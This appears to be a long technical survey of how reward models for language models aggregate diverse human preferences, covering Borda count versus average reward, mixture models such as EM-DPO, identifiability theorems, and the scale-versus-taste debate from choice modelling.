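
| Group | Short | Medium | Long | Chooses long over medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 | 95.3% |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 | 26.9% |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 | 26.9% |
| Whole population | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 49.7% |

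Long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones (1.33 versus 1) but win only 49.7% of votes against them. Short summaries also win 49.7% against medium ones, and long and short summaries tie. Medium summaries therefore have the highest Borda count, 50.3% compared with 49.8% for the other two. A language model trained hard on a reward model fitted to these votes would write medium summaries, which no group is keen on.

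A single Bradley-Terry model happens to fit all of these percentages exactly, with medium 0.013 ahead of the others. The population passes the loop test, and no model could achieve a lower loss. But a good fit doesn't guarantee that the ranking follows average reward.

The ranking also depends on how careful people are. If everyone in the example had λ = 0.5, long summaries would win 52.4% of votes against medium ones and move ahead of them. When λ is low, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant gaps, so votes reflect the size of people's preferences as well as their direction. More generally, Halpern and colleagues note that comparisons reliably reveal average reward only if choice probabilities are a linear function of the reward gap.

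The conclusion that medium is the wrong answer also assumes that λ = 1 for everyone. Suppose the people in the last group value medium summaries at 4 but judge carelessly, with λ = 0.25. Their choice probabilities stay the same, because 0.25 × 4 = 1, but the average reward of a medium summary rises from 1 to 2, which makes medium the best choice by either standard. Averaging rewards across people requires a common scale, and setting λ to 1 for everyone provides one by assuming that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences.

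### How the choice of alternatives changes the ranking

Borda count averages over the alternatives, so changing them can change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the population gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. Neither group ranks the third response first, but raising its share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% moves the first response above the second in the Borda ranking.

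Language models write the responses for most comparisons, and they often write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Each near-copy counts as another response that the others are compared against. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones, though someone still has to decide which responses count as similar.

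To see how often this sensitivity might matter, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They grouped respondents by party leaning and calculated each group's reward for an answer from the share who picked it. They used these rewards to calculate Borda counts for head-to-head comparisons between answers, then looked for a different mix of alternatives that would change the order. They found one for 306 questions (20%), and the top answer could change in 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the order.

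One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all answers were equally likely to appear as alternatives, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was the second or third choice in every political group. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first.

In most of the survey questions, though, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking, which Shirali and colleagues attribute to the groups answering in similar ways. The test's setup also fixes in advance which disagreement counts as taste, because it treats differences between parties as different rewards and all differences among people who lean the same way as chance. For example, a Republican who is certain to buy an electric car is treated as having the same reward as other Republicans and answering differently by chance.

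### What it takes to recover the average

Siththaranjan et al. and Shirali et al. each prove that no method can always recover the order of average rewards from anonymous comparisons. For example, suppose everyone in one population prefers A to B by 0.047, while in another, 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10. A wins 51.2% of comparisons in both populations, but its average reward is 0.047 higher than B's in the first and 2.3 lower in the second.

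A developer who knew everyone's preference type (the group that shares their reward function) could do better. Shirali and colleagues propose having one person of each type judge every pair and training only on unanimous verdicts. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that everyone picks A over everyone picking B are the product of the individual odds, so the log odds are the sum of the individual reward gaps. In the summary example, the gaps between long and medium are 3, −1 and −1, which add up to 1, so long summaries win 73% of the unanimous verdicts. However, only about 9% of the panels are unanimous. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the language model directly and is guaranteed to find the average must discard split verdicts. The alternatives include estimating each type's rewards separately, or a partial correction that needs two labels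 from the same person.

They tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, an open language model, on 160,800 response pairs from Anthropic's dataset. They replaced the human labels with choices by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length responses. Standard training used one label per pair, from a randomly chosen type. The resulting reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the unanimity method raised this to 93.9%. With DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%.

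The improvement appeared in all five repetitions of each experiment. However, the simulation kept drawing votes from all three types until they agreed, so the better models used many more judgments per pair. Collecting that many from human annotators would be expensive, and a company would need to know each annotator's type beforehand.

### Predicting a spread of rewards

Distributional preference learning, the method Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible rewards. In the simpler of two versions, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts that A beats B with probability

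Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as before. The other version spreads probability over a fixed list of reward levels. The spread is meant to capture influences on the choice that the model can't see, which Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, so it need not vanish with unlimited data.

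They first tried the method on artificial responses, each represented by a number from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's reward was its number. Above 0.8, the reward was either twice the number or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. As it should, the model predicted a wide spread of rewards only for responses above 0.8.

Their larger test used Anthropic's data, where some annotators had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. To summarise the spread, they calculated r², the share of the total variation in reward that comes from differences between responses' mean rewards. The simpler model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The method had detected the conflict between the instructions without data on which one each annotator had followed.

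The spread also helped reduce how often a reward model preferred harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and measured how often a reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed reward levels did so 32.1% of the time when responses were compared by their average predicted reward, but 13.4% when they were compared by the bottom 1% of their predicted range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, two points below the ordinary model's.

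However, a wide spread can have several causes. Hidden context, as Siththaranjan and colleagues define it, includes the annotator's identity, the instructions and random errors of judgment. By McFadden's equivalence, when each person judges only one pair, the model can learn the same means and spreads from people who waver as from people who differ permanently. The lower r² for harmlessness could therefore mean that people disagree more about harm than about helpfulness, or that they judge harm less reliably.

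The formula also describes noise better than differences in taste. It adds the two variances, which assumes that a person's reward for A carries no information about their reward for B. For example, people may differ widely in how much they like long summaries, but if two long summaries are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly all may choose the one without the mistake. A model that gives both summaries a wide spread of rewards predicts something close to a coin flip, so to predict the choice correctly it must understate how much people differ.

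### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps a single reward per response but changes the loss. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the size of the reward gap, while the new loss counts the comparisons in which the chosen response has the lower reward. With unlimited data, all that matters about a pair is which response most people choose and the size of that majority.

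They object to the standard loss because it gives people unequal weight. They analyse rewards that are weighted sums of features, with normally distributed differences between responses. The standard fit then points in the same direction as a weighted average of people's rewards, where each person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs and p is their chance of picking the first response. A pair contributes 0.25 if the person is equally likely to pick either response, and about 0.01 if they are 99% sure. Because the weight shrinks as preferences get stronger, feeling more strongly eventually adds almost nothing to a person's influence.

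The sign estimator recovers the order of average rewards if people's departures from the average are symmetric. Let t be A's average reward minus B's, and let e be the amount by which a person's own gap differs from t. The pooled chance of choosing A is g(t) = E[σ(t + e)]. If e is symmetric about zero, g(0) is one half, because σ(e) + σ(−e) = 1. Since g increases with t, the majority chooses A exactly when A has the higher average reward. Economists often assume that tastes are normally distributed, which satisfies the symmetry condition.

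The condition fails when a small group has intense preferences. In the population where 70% prefer A by 1 and 30% prefer B by 10, A still wins 51.2% of votes, so the sign estimator ranks A first even though the average preference favors B. It also picks medium in the summary example, because medium beats each alternative by 50.3% to 49.7%. The sign estimator corrects the standard fit's uneven weighting of people, but a majority vote doesn't measure how strongly the minority feels.

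Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, using personas built from interviews with real Americans. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a language model, for the probability that each persona would prefer one response to the other in 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a reward function to each persona's answers and treated these functions as the true preferences. With 200,000 simulated choices, the angle between the estimated and true average reward weights was 63° for standard training and 41° for the sign estimator (0° is a perfect match). The estimated reward ranked the two responses differently from the true average reward in about 13% of pairs with standard training and less than 8% with the sign estimator.

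The simulated tastes weren't symmetric, so some violation of the assumption did little harm here. The sign estimator also beat a method that used records of who made each choice to fit two, three or five separate types. Still, the simulated people differed only in a fixed set of feature weights, and they chose with exactly the errors that Bradley-Terry assumes. The 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* adds tests on real human feedback, where the method predicted preferences more accurately than standard training and several models with separate groups. Accurate predictions are useful, but they don't establish that the method recovered people's average reward, which nobody can observe in real data.

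The new loss has practical drawbacks. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps when two responses swap places, so the researchers train on a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen. The error in their guarantee shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. The method also learns the order of responses but not the size of the gaps between them.

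### The case for ranking by votes

If one language model has to serve everybody, ranking by votes may be acceptable. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly accepted responses. A response scores well if most people find it better than most alternatives, and divisive responses tend to score lower. Critics reply that this rewards blandness, as in the summary example.

A response that most people accept can also seriously harm a few. Shirali and colleagues give the example of a response that 90% of people slightly prefer to its alternative and 10% find offensive. It wins 56% of votes and has the higher Borda count, but its average reward is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the alternative.

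Even a small group can dominate average reward if its own rewards are large enough, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. They also note that Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, so using it doesn't stop people from trying to sway the result.

Halpern and colleagues report limits on how badly vote-based methods can do when all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same λ. They compare the best possible average reward with the average reward a method achieves. In the worst case for Borda count, the ratio of the two is at least about λ and at most a constant multiple of λ². When each person makes only one comparison, the worst-case ratio is at least about λ/2 for every method. Borda count may therefore fall far short of the best average when people choose sharply,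 but part of that loss comes from the data and would remain under any other rule.

Xiao and colleagues defend the standard fit differently, by proving that when each pair has at most one label, it gives the highest reward to any response that wins a majority against every other. If pairs have several labels, replacing each set with its majority verdict before training gives the same result. The fit is then equivalent to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. With one label per pair, however, the "majority" is one annotator's choice, so the guarantee applies to the recorded votes, any of which a second annotator might have reversed.

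Shirali and colleagues prefer the average, but they don't think even a model trained on it represents what a population values. They regard the model as a tool for making decisions, and say that how to combine people's preferences is a social and political question as well as a technical one.

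## Recovering preference types from pairwise choices

A single reward model ranks responses by Borda count and does not record which annotator made each choice. A mixture model, also called a latent class model, assumes that the population contains a few preference types, each with its own reward function. It estimates the types from the choices, without labels for which annotator belongs to which type.

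Suppose there are K types. Type k makes up a share w_k of the population, has the reward function r_k, and chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. A randomly drawn annotator then picks A over B with probability

P(A beats B) = Σ w_k σ(r_k(A) − r_k(B)).

The formula counts disagreement between types as taste and disagreement within a type as noise. With only one type (K = 1), this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and all disagreement is noise. Each extra type lets the model count more of the disagreement as taste, so the division depends heavily on K.

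*Modeling Preferences* (Pearce and Erosheva, 2023) gives two settings where preference types are plausible: voters from different parties judging candidates, and scientists with different training judging grant proposals.

### Expectation-maximisation with four annotators

The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm estimates both people's types and the reward function for each type. It starts with a guess, then alternates between training a separate reward model for each type, based on the current type estimates, and using those models to estimate each person's type from their choices.

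Suppose four annotators each judge five pairs, each with a long and a short response. Ana picks the long response five times, Ben and Chloe four times each, and Dev once. For simplicity, let reward depend only on length, so each type has a fixed chance of picking the long response. The developer assumes two equally common types and guesses that type 1 picks the long response 60% of the time and type 2 40%.

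The expectation step calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type. Ana's five choices have probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078 under type 1 and 0.4⁵ = 0.010 under type 2, so she has an 88% chance of being type 1. Ben and Chloe each have a 77% chance, and Dev has a 23% chance.

The maximisation step re-estimates the types, dividing each annotator's choices between them in these proportions. The new share of type 1 is the average of the four probabilities, 66%. Its chance of picking the long response is the weighted fraction of long choices:

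(0.88 × 5 + 0.77 × 4 + 0.77 × 4 + 0.23 × 1) / (5 × 2.66) = 81%.

The same calculation gives 47% for type 2. The developer then repeats both steps with the new values.

| | Share of type 1 | Type 1 picks long | Type 2 picks long | Chance that Dev is type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 50% | 60% | 40% | 23% |
| After one round | 66% | 81% | 47% | 5% |
| After two rounds | 68% | 86% | 35% | 1% |
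| After three rounds | 72% | 87% | 27% | 1% |
| Final values | 75% | 86% | 21% | 1% |

In the final row, the reward gap between long and short is 1.85 for type 1 and −1.34 for type 2. No round can make the recorded choices less probable, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum rather than the best solution overall.

The algorithm separated Dev from the others because his five choices were labeled as his. Now suppose the data are anonymous, and the developer has only 20 votes, 14 of them for the long response. From the same starting guess, EM takes one round to reach a type 1 that picks long 78% of the time and a type 2 that picks long 61% of the time, with shares of 54% and 46%. It stops there because this mixture gives exactly 70% long choices, and no other mixture can fit better. A starting guess of 90% and 20% leads instead to types that pick long 95% and 32% of the time, which fit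 equally well, so the two types come from the starting guess.

### EM with language models

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) adapted the algorithm to language models in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Their method, EM-DPO, builds on DPO, in which the increase in a response's probability during training implicitly defines its reward.

EM-DPO keeps one copy of the language model for each type. In the expectation step, it multiplies together the probabilities that a copy assigns to each of an annotator's choices, as in the calculation for Ana. In the maximisation step, it trains every copy on all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the probability that its annotator belongs to that copy's type.

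The multiplication makes sense only if the data show who made each choice. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) describes a related algorithm that infers a hidden type for each comparison separately. It could assign three of Ana's choices to one type and two to another, so its types group comparisons and may not correspond to groups of people.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on 1,500 simulated annotators, who each answered 32 questions, with answers based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. For each country, they compared the best-suited of the trained models with a single model for all annotators. The best-suited model predicted more choices correctly in Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), but fewer in Indonesia and Mexico.

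EM-DPO did better on the reward margin, the average gap in reward between chosen and rejected responses, and beat even models that were given the countries in training. The researchers suggest that it found structure within countries. However, a model can widen its margins by becoming more confident without getting more choices right. Picking the best of several models for each country also favours a method that trains several.

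For new users whose type is unknown, the researchers merge the models into one that limits the loss for the worst-served type. In the polling experiment, that loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary training.

### When anonymous pairs are enough

Two sets of theorems seem to disagree about whether anonymous pairs can ever reveal types. Counting equations and unknowns explains much of the difference.

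Suppose people of two types compare n responses in every possible pairing. Unlimited data would give one choice probability per pair, or n(n − 1)/2 in all. Only reward differences affect choices, so each type has n − 1 unknown rewards. Adding the share of type 1 makes 2n − 1 unknowns.

| Responses | Known probabilities | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 |
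| 6 | 15 | 11 |

With four responses, six equations can't be expected to determine seven unknowns. With five responses, there is one more equation than there are unknowns, but equations like these can still have several solutions.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that with at least five responses, the solution is unique for almost all rewards and shares, apart from swapping the names of the types. They rewrote the equations as polynomials and used algebraic geometry to show that if one well-behaved case has a unique solution, almost every case does. They verified such a case for five responses with a computer algebra program. They then extended the result to more responses by adding one at a time, since the two unknown rewards of each new response follow from linear equations.

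"Almost all" means here that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible rewards and shares, just as a line has zero area on a page. Statisticians call this generic identifiability, while strict identifiability allows no exceptions. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) uses this distinction to explain Zhao and Xia's 2019 proof that Bradley-Terry mixtures are not identifiable. They constructed an exception, which is compatible with the later theorem.

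Some exceptions matter a great deal for separating noise from taste. Chidambaram and colleagues describe a population in which half the people have one set of rewards and the other half have exactly the opposite. On every pair, A's share of the vote is

0.5σ(d) + 0.5σ(−d) = 0.5,

however large the gap d. A population that flips a coin every time produces the same votes, so here the data can't distinguish strong opposing tastes from pure noise.

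Preference types are also hard to recover in practice when a population is close to an exception. If the opposing camps make up 51% and 49%, the votes on any pair can differ from an even split by at most one percentage point. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 10,000 votes on the pair. Zhang and colleagues assume unlimited data and leave open how much a developer would need.

### When pairs are not enough

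The theorem also assumes exactly two types. Suppose instead that 40% of people have rewards r₁, 30% have rewards r₂ and 30% have the opposite rewards, −r₂. In every pair, the two opposing groups contribute 30 percentage points to the vote for each response. A single group that made up 60% of the population and chose by flipping coins would contribute the same amount. A two-type mixture of r₁ and coin-flippers therefore fits the votes perfectly, however many responses people compare, and the strong preferences of 60% of the population appear in it as noise.

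Chidambaram and colleagues set no limit on the number of types. In their analysis, a response's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and each person has their own weights. Their coin-flip example shows that one pairwise choice per person can't always identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many people. A 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues shows that one choice per person among three responses can identify it under certain conditions.

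In the coin-flip example, adding a third response distinguishes opposing preferences from random choice. Suppose half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half gives them −2, 0 and 2. Every pair splits evenly. When offered all three, people choose A and C about 44% of the time each and B only 12%, while coin-flippers would choose each a third of the time.

The theorem assumes that the features vary freely in every direction, that people's weights are unrelated to the responses they see, and that extreme weights are rare enough. A developer can meet the second condition by assigning prompts at random. The first is harder to check because nobody has a complete list of the features people care about in a piece of writing.

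Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, using a model without discrete types. Rewards follow a normal distribution across the population and can be correlated, so people who like one long summary may tend to like another. The share of people who prefer one item in a pair depends only on the average gap between the two rewards divided by the spread of that gap. A large average gap with a lot of disagreement can therefore produce the same split as a small gap with little disagreement.

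This model has more unknowns than there are pairwise probabilities to estimate them from. Once the arbitrary zero point and scale are fixed, n responses leave n(n − 1)/2 + n − 2 unknowns, which is n − 2 more than the number of pairs, so adding responses widens the gap. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that infinitely many correlation patterns fit any set of pairwise probabilities from such a model, and that best-of-three choices determine the pattern uniquely.

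The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions.

| Result | Types allowed | Rewards | Responses in common | Data from each person | Identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Exactly two | Any reward for each response | At least five, with every pair compared | One pair | Yes, almost always |
| Chidambaram and colleagues, pairs | Any number | Weighted sum of known features | No fixed set; features vary | One pair | Not in general |
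| Chidambaram and colleagues, three options | Any number | Weighted sum of known features | No fixed set; features vary | One choice among three | Yes, under the conditions above |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, pairs | A continuous spread | Normally distributed and correlated | Every pair | One pair | Never |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, three options | A continuous spread | Normally distributed and correlated | Every set of three | One choice among three | Yes |

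Several pairwise choices from the same person can replace the third option. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one person's choices determine that person's weights if the pairs are varied enough, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features. Liu, Lu and Sun's reward model had 2,048 features, far more than the number of comparisons most annotators make.

### Two responses per prompt

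Language-model datasets often contain only two responses to each prompt, and annotators don't compare responses to different prompts. If each response's reward could vary independently, 1,000 prompts would provide only 1,000 probabilities for estimating 2,001 unknowns. Zhang and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to these datasets because it requires five responses that people compare with one another.

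In practice, a reward model connects the prompts by giving similar responses similar rewards. That reduces the number of unknowns, but any types it finds depend on how it measures similarity and on the exact shape of the logistic curve.

Some developers collect the information that a single pair lacks, then discard it. A ranking of three or more responses, like those from InstructGPT's contractors, contains this information, but it is lost if the developer splits the rankings into pairs without recording which pairs came from the same ranking.

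How much the third option helps is less clear from experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated a population with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, in shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. Each person made one choice. For the two opposites, EM-DPO predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of choices correctly when trained on pairs, and 58.4% for both when trained on choices among three. Models trained with the personalities known reached 76.0% and 77.3%. For the third personality, the version trained on pairs did slightly better.

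Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found a similar gap between theory and practice. With simulated data, their correlated model learned the correct correlations from best-of-three choices, but from pairs it learned correlations that the simulation did not contain. In all 16 setups they also tried with real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the correlated model trained on pairs predicted choices less accurately than a plain logit model. Training on best-of-three choices removed most of that loss, but the gain over the plain model was at most two percentage points.

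Knowing the correlations can still change a decision. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the models to choose a two-item sushi menu, the plain model gave two kinds of tuna. The correlated model gave tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion but appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people found their favourite on the second menu.

### Matching the vote without identifying the voters

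*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* looks for a set of reward functions with weights that add up to one. It does not try to recover the true types, which it describes as impossible from anonymous data. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the functions that score one response higher have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. If 70% of annotators prefer A, functions with 70% of the weight should score A higher.

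The researchers measure the error as the average squared difference between the two votes. They prove that the number of functions needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε, and that removing functions that encode extreme preferences reduces accuracy only slightly. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate one step by step, training each new reward model on the error that remains. The resulting sets had a lower error than the best possible single reward function, which can only produce a 100% to 0% split on each pair.

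Many different sets of preference types can match the same pairwise votes. If half the population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks them A, C, B and half B, C, A. The natural compromise is B in the first population and C in the second, but a set of types calibrated to the votes could represent either population.

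The method also assumes that every annotator has a fixed preference on every pair, so it treats all disagreement as differences between people. Suppose instead that everyone shares the same rewards and makes Gumbel errors, as in the wavering population from the first section. Each draw of the errors ranks the responses, and a set containing those rankings in the right proportions matches the votes exactly. Rankings that favour B would make up 30% of the set's weight, although nobody in the population consistently prefers B. The researchers propose that a chatbot could pick a reward function at random for each user, but here that chatbot would, 30% of the time, give people the response they usually like less.

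The researchers don't claim that their functions correspond to people. They object to fixed groups because preferences change with context and people with the same background often disagree. Their method suits a developer who wants to show the range of opinion in the data, but it can't distinguish differences between people from variation within each person.

### Spurious types

A mixture model can find preference types that don't exist, even when each choice is linked to the person who made it. Suppose every annotator independently picks the long response with probability 0.7. After five judgments, 16% of them will have picked the short response more often by chance. In a group of four, there is about a 12% chance that at least one person will have picked the long response at most once, as Dev did.

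Adding a type never makes the best fit worse, because the new type can be identical to an existing one. In the example with Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices) is −12.2 with one type and −10.6 with two. The question is whether this improvement of 1.6 justifies the second type.

According to Pearce and Erosheva, researchers usually fit models with different numbers of types and pick one using a criterion for goodness of fit. The Bayesian information criterion, a common choice, subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size for every number that the model estimates. A model with one type estimates one number and a model with two types estimates three, so the penalty for adding the second type is the logarithm of the sample size. If the sample size is four people, the penalty is 1.4 and two types score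 better. If it is 20 choices, the penalty is 3.0 and one type scores better. There is a case for counting either people or choices, and with so little data the criterion can't show whether Dev is different or unlucky.

*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) describes an approach in which the analyst treats the number of types as unknown and gives each possible number a prior probability. With enough data, the approach finds the right number if people within each type choose exactly as the model assumes. Pearce and Erosheva use it for rankings and ratings.

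More data can make the estimated number of preference types less accurate when the model assumes the wrong shape for the groups. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that, with even slight errors in that shape, the probability of any particular finite number of groups goes to zero as data accumulate, because the model keeps adding groups to compensate. If the analyst sets a maximum, the estimate usually settles there. The theorem covers models such as mixtures of normal distributions and requires the mixture to be identifiable, which generally rules out anonymous pairs. It therefore suggests, but does not prove, that preference data have the same problem.

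The same thing can happen when annotators differ in λ. In the earlier population, all annotators share one reward function, but half have λ = 0.5 and half have λ = 3.5. Because Bradley-Terry absorbs λ into the rewards, a mixture with enough linked data will find two types that rank all responses in the same order, with reward gaps seven times larger in one than in the other. These types reflect differences in care rather than preference. If λ or taste varies continuously, no finite number of types will fit exactly, and a larger dataset will support more types. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably lie on a spectrum and defend discrete types as a standard approximation.

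An analyst can merge types that seem to describe the same group. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) discusses this for cases where the model gets a cluster's shape wrong and may fit several components to one real cluster. But the data alone don't determine which components belong together, so the analyst needs outside information. In the example with λ, an analyst who noticed that both types ranked everything in the same order would have good reason to merge them.

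Developers can also choose the number of types by testing predictions on held-out people. Chidambaram and colleagues did this with validation data from each simulated group and settled on four types for both of their datasets. Accuracy showed no trend as they added types, so they relied on the reward margin, which peaked at four or rose only slightly beyond it. Four matches the number of countries in the polling data, but the personality data contained only three types. This procedure requires many linked choices from each person in the validation set, even when the model trains on one choice per person.

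## Telling a careless annotator from one with different tastes

Linked data let a developer study one annotator at a time. Suppose an annotator answers so many questions that the developer knows their chance of choosing either response in any pair. If the annotator doesn't always choose the same response from a pair, the developer still can't tell whether they are careless or have only a weak preference.

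### Only the product of λ and reward is identifiable

Suppose reward is a weighted sum of two features, accuracy and brevity. If A scores x₁ points higher than B on accuracy and x₂ points higher on brevity, an annotator with weights w₁ and w₂ chooses A with probability

σ(λ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)) = σ(λw₁x₁ + λw₂x₂).

λ appears on the right-hand side only in the products λw₁ and λw₂, and the choices depend only on those products. The table compares two annotators, Eva and Finn.

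| | Weights | λ | λ × weights | Chooses A if it is 1 point more accurate | Chooses A if it is 1 point briefer | Chooses A if it is 1 point more accurate and 2 points less brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | (2, 1) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 73% | 62% | 50% |
| Finn | (1, 0.5) | 1 | (1, 0.5) | 73% | 62% | 50% |

Eva cares twice as much as Finn about both features but chooses half as precisely, so repeating the questions doesn't tell them apart. Each has a 73% chance of choosing the preferred item in the first pair, and so a 61% chance of making the same choice if shown the pair twice. More repeats would measure the 73% more accurately but wouldn't separate strength of preference from noise.

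The choices do reveal how heavily an annotator weighs accuracy relative to brevity. Both annotators are indifferent when one response is one point more accurate and the other is two points better on brevity, so both weigh accuracy twice as heavily. An annotator whose products are (0.5, 1) has different relative weights from Eva, whatever their λ. One whose products are (0.5, 0.25) has the same relative weights as Eva, and either chooses half as precisely or cares half as much.

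Researchers who simulate annotators rely on this equivalence. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates choices that become noisier as the temperature, 1/λ, increases. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every reward gap, so an annotator who was right 90% of the time on some pair would be right 75% of the time.

The ambiguity matters when a developer combines different people's preferences. In the earlier example about summaries, changing one group's assumed λ from 1 to 0.25 changed which summary had the highest average reward, even though every vote stayed the same.

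*Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each group of annotators with shared values its own scores and its own learned temperature. If the network can rescale a group's scores freely, it can double both the scores and the temperature without changing any prediction, so a high temperature is only weak evidence that the group is unsure of its preferences.

### The dispute in choice modelling

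Researchers in marketing and transport faced this problem before developers of language models did. Their standard tool, mixed logit, assumes that everyone chooses by the logit rule but gives each person their own weights, usually drawn from a normal distribution across the population. The marketing researcher Jordan Louviere and others argued that much of the variation in these weights was variation in scale, meaning that people who choose more randomly have weights that are all smaller by the same factor.

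Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, a paper published in 2010, proposed a model with both kinds of variation. In its simplest version, person n has the weights

λ_n(w + η_n),

where w is the average weights, η_n is the person's own departure from them, and λ_n is a positive multiplier that applies to every weight. The departures are normally distributed and the multipliers lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms are normal. If every λ_n is 1, this is mixed logit. If every η_n is zero, people differ only in scale.

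The models were fitted to data from ten experiments in which people made hypothetical choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On two criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with varying scale always performed best. This was the general model in seven experiments and the scale-only model in three. The general model better explained people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and people who chose nearly at random.

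Fiebig and colleagues accepted that pure scale differences are "observationally equivalent" to proportionally larger or smaller weights. Their model separates scale from taste by assuming a particular distribution for each.

Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, called attempts to separate the two "misguided". A multiplier shared by all of an annotator's weights makes them rise and fall together, and mixed logit can already represent that correlation. Taste can also produce it, since an annotator who cares a lot about accuracy may care a lot about sources too, however carefully they read. If the general model, which includes the multiplier, fits better, the reason may be that a lognormal multiplied by a normal gives a more flexible shape than a normal alone.

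They demonstrated this with a Danish experiment in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They modeled both the tastes and the scale as lognormal. The last column is the estimated standard deviation of the log of the scale.

| What varies between people | Numbers estimated | Log-likelihood | Spread of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes, uncorrelated | 4 | −9,462.84 | Assumed to be 0 |
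| Tastes, uncorrelated, and scale | 5 | −9,326.45 | 1.86 |
| Tastes, correlated | 5 | −9,326.70 | Assumed to be 0 |
| Tastes, correlated, and scale | 6 | −9,323.86 | 0.12 |

Multiplying two lognormal quantities gives another lognormal quantity, so the two five-parameter models are the same model written in different ways. Their fits differ only through simulation error. Yet in one, a person one standard deviation above the median has more than six times the median scale, while in the other everyone has the same scale.

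The spread of scale in the last row, 0.12, is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but that isn't evidence that scale is constant. Three numbers fully describe how two lognormal tastes vary together, and the model in that row uses four, so many different spreads of scale would fit the data equally well.

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, give an example with several sources of correlation. People who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing, which makes the two weights positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing want the rebate but not the loan, which lowers the correlation, and differences in scale raise it again. An estimated correlation of 0.3 would be the net result of all three, and we can't tell from the choices how much each contributed.

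A mixed logit with K weights has K(K − 1)/2 correlations, or 45 for ten weights. The usual form of the Fiebig model replaces them with one scale parameter, which captures as much of the correlation as it can, whatever the source. According to Hess and Train, if a test can't reject the restricted model in favour of the full one, the correlations are compatible with scale being their only source, although the data may be too limited to show other sources.

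The same argument applies to models with separate preference types. Ordinary types can already differ in scale, so a model with three types and two levels of scale is a restricted version of a model with six types. Some analysts nevertheless describe adding scale classes within each type as separating carelessness from preference.

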